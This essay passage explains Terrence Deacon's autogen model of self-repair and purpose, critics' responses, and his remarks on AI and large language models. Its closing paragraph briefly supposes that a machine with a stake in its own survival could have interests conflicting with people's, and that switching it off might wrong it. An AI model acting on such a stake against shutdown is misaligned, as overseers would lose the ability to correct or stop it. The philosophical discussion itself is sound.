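The shell forms by self-assembly, a process similar to crystal growth. Its molecules have shapes that fit together, and they join into a closed container. This requires a high concentration of shell molecules, and that concentration falls as the shell grows.

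The two processes become linked if the reaction that makes F also releases the shell molecule, G, as a by-product. Catalysis then replaces the shell molecules that the growing shell uses up. Shells form most readily where catalysis is fastest, so they are likely to close around some of the catalysts. Once a shell has closed, catalysis inside it soon stops for lack of raw material, but C and F can no longer drift apart. The result is an inert particle that contains what it needs to start again.

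If the shell breaks near raw materials, the catalysts spill out and make more C, F and G until a new shell closes around some of them. If enough molecules have spread out, two shells may form instead of one, so repair and reproduction are the same process. If there are no raw materials nearby, or the catalysts are too widely scattered, the autogen is permanently lost.

Over many cycles, new molecules can replace all the original ones. Stray molecules also get in while the shell is open. The system makes more of those that take part in its reactions, and later generations lose the rest. Autogens can therefore vary and pass on their variations, which is enough for a limited form of natural selection.

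### An end of its own

Many things move toward an end state without having a purpose. A stone falls until it reaches the ground, and sugar in tea spreads until it is evenly concentrated. Deacon and Miguel García-Valdecasas, of the University of Navarra, call these processes terminal, because they stop when no further change in that direction is possible. They call a process target-directed if it does work to reach some other state. A thermostat also keeps a room away from the temperature it would drift to, but somebody else chose the setting and benefits from the warmth.

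Unlike the thermostat's work, the autogen's repair benefits nothing outside it. In *Origins of biological teleology*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) say the beneficiary is the two processes' dependence on each other, which they call the hologenic constraint. This dependence outlasts any particular molecule and makes its own repair possible. They conclude that the autogen's target is its own continuation. Because the autogen can miss that target, outcomes can be good or bad for it, whereas a stone that stops halfway down a hill has not failed at anything.

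Many biologists would say that natural selection already explains purpose, so no such model is needed. On that view, eyes are for seeing because seeing helped the ancestors of animals that have eyes. Deacon and García-Valdecasas reply that selection acts only on things that reproduce, and reproduction takes organized work, so some directed work must have come before selection. One could object that selection could also act on a molecule that merely copied itself. They answer that such a molecule cannot correct a faulty copy, and that only an outside observer could call the copy faulty.

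### From damage to information

In the 2021 paper, Deacon went further and tried to explain how one molecule could come to carry information about others. His explanation has three stages, which roughly parallel Peirce's icon, index and symbol. The basic autogen responds to every kind of damage in the same way, and Deacon treats this lack of distinction as the simplest form of iconic interpretation.

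In the second stage, molecules of raw material stick to the outside of the shell and weaken it. The shell then tends to break where raw materials are plentiful, which is where repair and reproduction are most likely to succeed. The number of molecules stuck to the shell works as an index of how favourable the surroundings are. Natural selection can adjust the breaking point, because autogens that open at the right concentration of raw materials will leave more copies.

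The third stage deals with a problem that limits how complex an autogen can become. Most of the possible reactions among its molecules are useless or harmful, and their number rises steeply as the kinds of molecule increase. Ten kinds can pair up in 45 ways, and a hundred in 4,950. Deacon's solution draws on the physicist Freeman Dyson's suggestion that the building blocks of RNA originally carried energy, as ATP still does in cells. An autogen could store these energy carriers safely by linking them into chains. Catalysts would stick to a chain wherever their shapes fitted, and those that ended up side by side would react more often. Autogens whose chains brought the right catalysts together would do better, so the order of the links would come to record which reactions the system needs.

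This reverses the usual account, in which life begins with a molecule that carries information. Deacon thinks the working system came first and RNA or DNA later took over part of the job of keeping it in order. He acknowledges that this falls well short of explaining the genetic code. The systems theorist Howard Pattee, on whose work he builds, warned that the chemistry becomes more speculative at every step. Deacon accepted this for the later stages but not for the basic autogen, which uses only known kinds of reactions.

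### A simulation, but no specimen

Even so, nobody is known to have made an autogen, and in the 2021 paper Deacon called it "as yet physically unrealized". In *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System* (2023), his reply to sixteen commentaries on that paper, he predicted that someone would eventually find autogens in seawater, in deep petroleum deposits or on another planet. He suggested searching for virus-like protein complexes that contain no nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA and DNA.

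Deacon made a computer simulation with Leijnen and Heskes, two researchers from Radboud University in the Netherlands. In *Exploring Constraint*, they scattered 1,000 particles of raw material over a grid of 100 squares and let them move at random. Catalysts C and F helped to make each other, and one of the reactions also released G particles. The G particles stuck together into crystals, which trapped any catalysts on the same square and released them when a G particle broke off.

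The researchers measured order by how unevenly the G particles were spread over the grid. They calculated H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 100, where pᵢ is the share of the particles on square i. H is 1 if the particles are spread evenly over all 100 squares, 0.5 if spread evenly over ten, and 0 if they are all on one.

After 1,000 steps, the researchers made the crystals more likely to break up. For comparison, they ran an unlinked version without catalysts, in which G particles appeared at the same rate but in random places. Under moderate disruption, the linked system kept its order while the unlinked one largely lost it. Under severe disruption, the linked crystals broke up too, and with no added disruption, the unlinked system was more orderly. The link therefore helped the system resist damage, as Deacon's theory predicts.

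In another experiment, each new crystal had a randomly chosen limit of one to five catalysts. The five kinds of crystal remained about equally common without the link, with an evenness of 0.995 on the same scale from 0 to 1. With the link, evenness fell to 0.649 because some kinds were more successful than others, which is a rudimentary form of selection.

The simulation supports the logic of the autogen but provides little evidence about its chemistry. The program's rules made crystals trap catalysts, so it could not test whether real shells would close around catalysts before the catalysts drifted away. The simulation also left out energy, which Deacon's thermodynamic argument depends on.

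### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers disagreed about *Incomplete Nature*. In 2012 the philosopher Colin McGinn criticized it in the New York Review of Books, as did the philosopher Jerry Fodor in the London Review of Books. Daniel Dennett was more sympathetic in the Quarterly Review of Biology, although his own account of purpose relied mainly on natural selection. Fodor had spent much of his career on how a thought comes to be about one thing and not another. The autogen does little to explain this, since the only thing it can be said to represent is itself.

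In *Incomplete Nature*, a review for BioScience, Doyle (2012) called the autogen ingenious but disliked Deacon's invented vocabulary, and would have kept "thermodynamic" instead of "homeodynamic", for instance. He also rejected the emphasis on absence, arguing that ideas have to be embodied in something and are then present like anything else. When he chooses chocolate, he thinks about chocolate and hardly at all about the other flavours. Deacon's later papers come close to conceding this. García-Valdecasas and Deacon write that a constraint does no work by itself and only channels work that energy does. The wall of a cylinder is such a constraint, and it is physically present. The theory needs constraints, but it doesn't have to claim that absences are causes.

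The reviewer in Anthropoetics who had greatly admired *The Symbolic Species* strongly recommended *Incomplete Nature* and found both the autogen and the account of RNA and DNA persuasive. But the reviewer was disappointed that the book contains nothing about language and, in the reviewer's opinion, never provides the long-awaited explanation of consciousness. This is a serious gap in a book subtitled *How Mind Emerged from Matter*. García-Valdecasas and Deacon have since said that explaining the steps from the autogen to human purposes will take much more work.

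### Does self-repair amount to purpose?

Several commentators on the 2021 paper thought the autogen was too passive to have purposes. Don Favareau, who is otherwise receptive to the theory, noted that it depends on chance breakages. Froese (2021) rejected what he called its "passive individualism" and doubted that a system that only reacts to outside events could have norms of its own. Deacon replied that seeds and spores can lie inert for years until something outside triggers them, yet they aren't considered dead. He thinks the source of the energy or the trigger doesn't matter, so long as the system itself supplies the constraints that turn the energy into repair.

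The philosopher Ruth Millikan asked what, in plain terms, counts as an "interpretant", Peirce's word for the response that a sign produces. Deacon answered that the broken shell is the sign, the possible destruction of the system is what it is about, and the repair is the interpretant.

A reader could accept this account of the chemistry and still doubt that the words fit. García-Valdecasas and Deacon consider the objection that a crystal would also qualify, since it too passes on its form. They answer that a disturbed crystal may return to its old pattern once the disturbance is over, but does no work to counter it. It is not clear that the autogen does such work either. Deacon calls its catalytic phase endergonic, meaning that it takes in energy, but he also says that the reactions run from higher to lower energy once a catalyst has lowered the barrier. If so, every step of the repair is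 as spontaneous as sugar dissolving. The process is unusual in that the shell closes while there is still raw material outside, leaving the system at rest but able to start again.

Whether to call this resting state a goal is partly a matter of definition. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who also modelled life as a self-producing system, held that purposes belong to an observer's description and not to the system. García-Valdecasas and Deacon disagree because each autogen is produced by its predecessor and doesn't merely resemble it to an observer. This is a good argument that the continuity is real, but it does not show that continuing is good for the autogen, which it would have to be for the autogen to have an end of its own.

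### Juarrero, Thompson and the question of credit

Some critics charged that the book drew on Alicia Juarrero's *Dynamics in Action* (1999) and Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) without acknowledging them. McGinn had pointed out the similarities in his review. The most persistent of these critics was Michael Lissack, executive director of the Institute for the Study of Coherence and Emergence.

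Berkeley investigated and cleared Deacon of plagiarism. Higher Ed Dive reported that the committee found "considerable overlap in the issues discussed" but concluded that he had simply pursued a line of thought similar to Juarrero's. The committee also found that a "relentless e-mail and Internet campaign" had unfairly damaged his reputation. Its finding of no plagiarism doesn't settle whether, as a matter of scholarship, he should have discussed the two books.

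Deacon does differ from Juarrero and Thompson on a central point. Both draw on dynamical systems theory, which describes how order arises and persists in systems with many interacting parts. In *Incomplete Nature*, Deacon denies that this is enough to explain life or mind, because self-organizing processes run down unless something prevents it. Thompson also builds on Maturana and Varela's model, which is based on the living cell. García-Valdecasas and Deacon object that such theories require only that a system's parts produce one another in a circle, and so assume the unity that needs explaining. They prefer to start from something like a virus, because it is simple enough to show how that unity could arise.

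They made this comparison in 2024, more than twelve years after the book. When Froese complained that the 2021 paper had left out the whole tradition of research on self-producing systems, Deacon called the criticism fair and said he had never systematically compared his model with the others.

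## From a theory of purpose to remarks on AI (2018 to 2026)

In 2018 Deacon took his theory of signs to researchers who build learning machines. For a conference in Tokyo on development in children and robots, he and the psychologist Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi wrote about symbol grounding, the problem of how arbitrary signs such as words connect to what they refer to. Stevan Harnad, who named the problem in 1990, compared a computer that handles only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where each unknown word is defined only by more unknown words.

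In *Ungrounding symbols in language development* (2018), Rączaszek-Leonardi and Deacon argued that the problem is hard partly because people usually start with symbols and look for a way to attach them to the world. Babies spend their first year pointing, reaching, gesturing and handing things back and forth. The first words they hear are part of these exchanges, so the words are connected to the world from the start, and the puzzle is how they become detached from it. In a companion paper, *Language Development From an Ecological Perspective*, Rączaszek-Leonardi, Nomikou and colleagues (2018) illustrated the process with everyday examples from studies of young children.

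Deacon explained the idea more simply in his 2020 interview with Preosti and colleagues, saying that a child has to "throw away that groundedness and yet not lose the reference". Once a word no longer depends on a nearby object, its relations to other words have to keep it connected to its meaning. Deacon thinks grammar and syntax do much to maintain this connection, because they have absorbed many of the relations children first learn by pointing and gesturing.

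Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, learn the relations among words without the earlier stage of pointing and handing things over. Deacon regards that as a serious lack. But if those relations reflect much of what children learn from objects and people, a machine that learns them should learn some of that too, which would help to explain why LLMs do so well.

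### Cats, behaviorism and staying alive

The Berkeley students also asked Deacon how close AI systems were to capturing what brains do. He said that a neuron has to stay alive and that its signalling and metabolism affect each other in complicated ways, but that nothing in a computer is trying to stay alive. He added that a computer's units of information are states, such as a pattern of charge in a memory chip, whereas thinking and perceiving are processes.

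He then compared neural networks to behaviorism, the school of psychology that studied only inputs and outputs because nobody could see what the brain did in between. Engineers give a network many inputs, strengthen the connections that lead to the output they want and weaken the others. The comparison describes the training fairly, but it doesn't show that a network cannot think. A rat that presses a button for water has also learned from reward, and it has a mind. Researchers can also read every connection in an artificial network, which the behaviorists could not do with a rat's brain.

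Deacon's example was learning to recognize cats. A network might need thousands or even millions of pictures, while a three-year-old can tell what is and isn't a cat after seeing three cat faces. He concluded that computers were doing something fundamentally different from brains, but when he asked whether anyone would ever build devices that work like brains, he answered "Probably so". He also asked whether we should want to, and answered "Probably not". He didn't give his reasons.

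The claim about cats concerns ability, so later results can test it. The comparison was not quite even, because the child has already spent three years looking at things. A model with a great deal of earlier training can now often learn a new category from a few examples too. It still needs far more words to learn a language than any child hears, so Deacon was right that the two learn very differently. But this difference has not kept machines from doing difficult work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to many hours in 2026. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

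### Why energy matters to a brain

Deacon developed the point about metabolism with Michael Jacob and Judith Ford of the University of California, San Francisco. *Cognition is entangled with metabolism* (Jacob, Ford and Deacon, 2023) points out that engineers design a computer so that fluctuations in its power supply don't affect its answers. Neurons are much less insulated from such fluctuations. They have to keep pumping ions across their membranes, need time to recover after a burst of signals, and respond differently when their energy supply changes.

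Jacob and his co-authors call information "shallow" if its content is unrelated to the energy and material that carry it, and "deep" if the two are inseparable. They illustrate the difference with a hand-held metal detector. Like a brain, it uses energy to stay ready to respond. But a person has to maintain it, tune it to the right materials and interpret its signals. A brain has no outside user to do these things, and some of what it detects matters to its own survival.

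Jacob and colleagues think the brain's background activity carries information about the state of the organism and what it is ready to do. Researchers who use brain scans commonly subtract activity at rest from activity during a task, as if the background were noise. Upkeep, which sustains this background activity, takes up to a third of the energy neurons use. Jacob and colleagues also propose that some brain regions mobilize energy for others before it is needed. The philosopher Matthew Segall writes in Footnotes2Plato's *Goals Go All the Way Down* that Deacon later cited recordings in which metabolic changes came before measurable electrical activity in some regions.

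The 2023 paper mainly proposes a way to combine two kinds of brain recording to investigate this. If the experiments succeed, they will show that energy use is part of how brains handle information, but a machine might still do the same job in another way. The paper also mentions thermodynamic and energy-aware computing, two newer approaches in which the physics of the device does matter to the computation.

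In March 2023, just before it appeared, Deacon gave a talk at New York University on the difference between computing and thinking. In the abstract, which Coble (2023) posted in *Recordings for N. Katherine Hayles and Terrence W. Deacon Event*, he complained that people reduce three different meanings of "information" to the properties of a signal. He ended by rewriting Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" as "I feel therefore I'm real".

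### Language models as "symbolic DNA"

In June 2025 Deacon returned to LLMs in a paper with Parham Pourdavood and Jacob. Pourdavood trained in computer and cognitive science at Berkeley and leads AI research at Human Energy, a project in which Deacon has also taken part. In *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics*, Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon (2025) reject the familiar descriptions of an LLM as an autonomous intelligence and as programmed mimicry. They propose that an LLM does for human culture roughly what DNA does for a cell, an analogy based on four features.

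The first is compression. In the conversation that Segall describes, Deacon said that evolution compresses into the genome the ways of developing that have worked. Training similarly reduces an enormous body of writing to patterns that a model can store. Pourdavood and his co-authors call these patterns "fossils". A model preserves how people's words fit together but not the situations in which people used them, much as a fossil preserves how an animal's bones fitted together but not its life.

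Decompression is the reverse process. A genome doesn't specify every detail of a body. Physics, the embryo's surroundings and the interactions among its cells supply the rest. For LLMs, the paper gives this role to people, who make the patterns meaningful by interpreting them.

Externalization means keeping the patterns in a medium separate from the activity that produced them. DNA preserves what is useful to a cell without describing the cell's goals, and an LLM preserves a culture's regularities without understanding what it is like to live in that culture. Recursion is the resulting loop, in which people use a model's output in new work and so change the culture the patterns came from.

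Like DNA in a test tube, an LLM stored on a disk produces nothing. Both hold a great deal of useful structure without understanding any of it. The analogy also fits Deacon's view that working systems came before DNA.

The comparison with DNA fits less well at decompression. A cell has to read DNA before the DNA has any effect, but a computer can turn a model's stored patterns into fluent text before anyone reads a word. If the text is a program, another computer can run it, and it may do something useful or harmful without anyone having interpreted it. A person may still have wanted the program without supplying the meaning of each line.

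Another difference is that natural selection removes many genes that harm their carriers, while a body of text contains errors that people have repeated for centuries. Developers do select what goes into training, and they train models further based on which answers succeed. A model therefore reflects more than what people wrote, but this further training is also a kind of selection by results, which could fit the comparison with DNA.

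In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) makes much of the same point without biology, describing generative AI as mechanized tradition. He argues that it retrieves and recombines formulas, and that this is less of an insult than it sounds because human culture is also pretty formulaic. Tradition is in some ways a closer comparison than DNA, because cells depend on DNA, whereas a culture can survive without LLMs, as every culture did until recently.

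Pourdavood and his co-authors think LLMs are valuable mainly for helping people examine themselves and play with new hypotheses. A model can recombine old ideas in a "low-stakes, simulated environment", and people can then decide which combinations to keep. Spare gene copies play a similar role in *Falling Up*. Pourdavood later described a harmonious relationship in which LLMs don't compete with people, in a Brussels talk announced in CLEA's *LLMs as Humanity's DNA* (2025).

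"Low-stakes" is accurate for someone trying out ideas with a chatbot, but much less so when a model can act on live computer systems. Treating LLMs as part of culture doesn't make them harmless either. The essay *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* takes a similar view of what they are, but stresses that earlier technologies of this kind transformed societies for good and ill.

### The mirror and the deep fake

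Deacon was blunter in interviews. In 2025 he told Ilia Delio, the host of Hunger for Wholeness, that "artificial intelligence" is a terrible name for a simulation of intelligence. People can simulate the orbits of the planets very well, but the simulation has no gravity or mass. In the same way, he said, AI has no mind, no values, and no truth or falsity except what people impose on it.

Some simulations do produce the real thing, which weakens this comparison. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a program that simulates someone doing long division gets a real answer. People disagree about whether thinking is more like the storm or the division. Deacon's reasons for likening it to the storm come from his theory of life, not from the comparison with planets.

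In the second part of the interview, released in September 2025, Deacon compared people who are fascinated by AI to Narcissus, who mistook his reflection for another person and stared at it until he died. He said that a reflection has no depth or life, but that people use mirrors to take care of their own bodies. After finishing *Falling Up*, he plans to write a book on this subject, possibly subtitled "Why Computers Don't Think and Brains Don't Compute". A tool can be useful because it differs from us, as a shovel is useful because it is stiffer than a hand, and he thinks that people who confuse thinking with computing won't work out how to combine them.

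He also told Hunger for Wholeness that such tools reduce people's autonomy somewhat. Many people no longer remember their relatives' phone numbers and are helpless without their phones. But shared tools let people do things that none could do alone, and Deacon guesses that the James Webb Space Telescope drew on the work of millions of people. Because everybody depends on the tools, people have to cooperate to keep them working.

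Some versions of this bargain in evolution are unattractive, such as that of the worker bee, which gives up reproduction and may die defending the colony. Deacon prefers the example of about 20 forms of multicellular life whose members can live independently at some times and join together at others. But dependence on an LLM may be less mutual than he hopes, because each user needs the company that runs it far more than the company needs that user.

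In May 2026 Deacon called AI a "deep fake of intelligence" on The Trajectory, a podcast hosted by Daniel Faggella. In Faggella's summary, Deacon meant that LLMs can simulate language convincingly without wanting, knowing or caring about what is true. That is a reasonable warning about a chatbot that talks about its feelings, but the phrase fits a working computer program written by an LLM less well, because the program works the same whether or not its author cared about it. According to Closer To Truth, Deacon himself used AI to generate a podcast episode about his work on the origin of molecular information.

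### Does meaning need a living interpreter?

Deacon built the argument behind these remarks over decades. It starts with Peirce's point that a sign refers to something only if something interprets it. Deacon adds that an interpreter must have something at stake, and that only a system that works to maintain itself has anything at stake. His simplest example of such a system is the self-repairing autogen. Computers don't maintain themselves, because people power them, repair them and decide what they are for. The words an LLM produces therefore have meaning for its users but not for the LLM itself.

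N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who took part in the New York event with Deacon, admires his account of how signs began but rejects his conclusions about computers. In *Can Computers Create Meanings?* (2019), she calls his mistake "biologism". The first living things had to maintain themselves because nothing else could do it for them. Computers appeared in a world that already had people in it, and they develop through partnership with people, so she sees no reason to require them to be autonomous.

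Hayles also disputes Deacon's claim in *Incomplete Nature* that a finished computation leaves behind only rearranged matter and energy. She replies that all 7.4 billion people then alive might have to work full time to match what computers do. This shows how much computers do for people, but not that the results mean anything to the computer. She has a stronger case against his description of computers as "conduits through which people (programmers) express themselves". That description fits a payroll program, but nobody writes an LLM's sentences into it, and its programmers often can't predict them.

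In a later essay, *Modes of Cognition*, Hayles argues that LLMs have cognitive capabilities. She requires a cognitive system to sense, interpret, respond flexibly, anticipate and learn. A thermostat fails this test, and so does a frog without a brain. In an 1853 experiment, such a frog could still wipe acid off its belly but could not learn. She thinks plants pass. She thinks LLMs pass too, because they vary their answers to suit the context, anticipate how people will react and learn from training. An LLM cannot sense its physical surroundings, so she has to stretch the requirement for sensing by counting the representations it builds from human writing as a "conceptual environment".

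Hayles also points out that words get meaning from other words, or dictionaries would be useless. Deacon can hardly reject this, since he made the same point using the story of the boy who cried wolf. He could answer that an LLM never had a link to objects. But the people who wrote its training text did, and it is hard to say how much of that link the text preserves.

Deacon and Hayles agree about the facts more than they seem to. Hayles grants that LLMs have no emotions, desires or preferences, no experience of the physical world and no self in the human sense. They disagree mainly about whether something that wants nothing can have cognition, and her five requirements for cognition don't include wanting.

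The biologist Michael Levin has a more basic objection. He doubts that a sharp line separates things with purposes from things without them. In his 2025 dialogue with Deacon, which hardly touched on AI, Levin said any system capable of error already has a norm to meet. Even models of simple gene networks can learn. For Levin, goals go "all the way down", and the large purposes of animals grew out of much smaller ones.

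Deacon replied by asking who benefits. In a comment also published on Footnotes2Plato, Levin says that it is "all about the observer", and that noticing agency in something as simple as a sorting algorithm takes hard work. If a sorting algorithm leaves two numbers in the wrong order, that is an error for the person who wanted a sorted list, but it is hard to see how it could be bad for the algorithm. Levin's standard therefore seems too easy to meet. Deacon's standard has a problem too, since it is not obvious that a broken shell is bad for an autogen. If self-repair without any feeling is enough to give a molecular system a stake, Deacon needs to explain why a machine that repaired itself would not have one.

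Deacon's "Probably so" in 2020 suggests that he objects to present machines, not to every possible one. A robot that found its own energy and rebuilt its own parts in order to keep going would be a much harder case for him than a chatbot, however well the chatbot wrote.

This is also why METR's results don't refute the claim about purpose. An agent that works on a program for hours, testing it and correcting its mistakes, is working toward a target, as a thermostat does. In both cases the target and the benefit are somebody else's, however long the task takes. The results do count against a stronger claim, that difficult intellectual work requires purposes of one's own. Deacon has not clearly said this, but the terms "simulation" and "deep fake" encourage readers to think the work must be flawed. If a system that wants nothing can do work that takes a skilled person many hours, then wanting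 explains less about intelligence than his theory might suggest.

### AI risk and regulation

Deacon appears to have taken no public position on regulating AI or slowing its development. His warnings are mostly about people, who may misunderstand their own minds, be taken in by AI that reflects them, or give up too much autonomy. His remark "Probably not" is the closest he has come to a recommendation about what to build.

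His theory doesn't imply that present systems are safe, because a machine that wants nothing can still do great damage while pursuing a target that somebody gave it. The theory suggests a reason for "Probably not", although Deacon hasn't offered it. A machine with a stake in its own survival could have interests that conflict with ours, and we could wrong it by switching it off.
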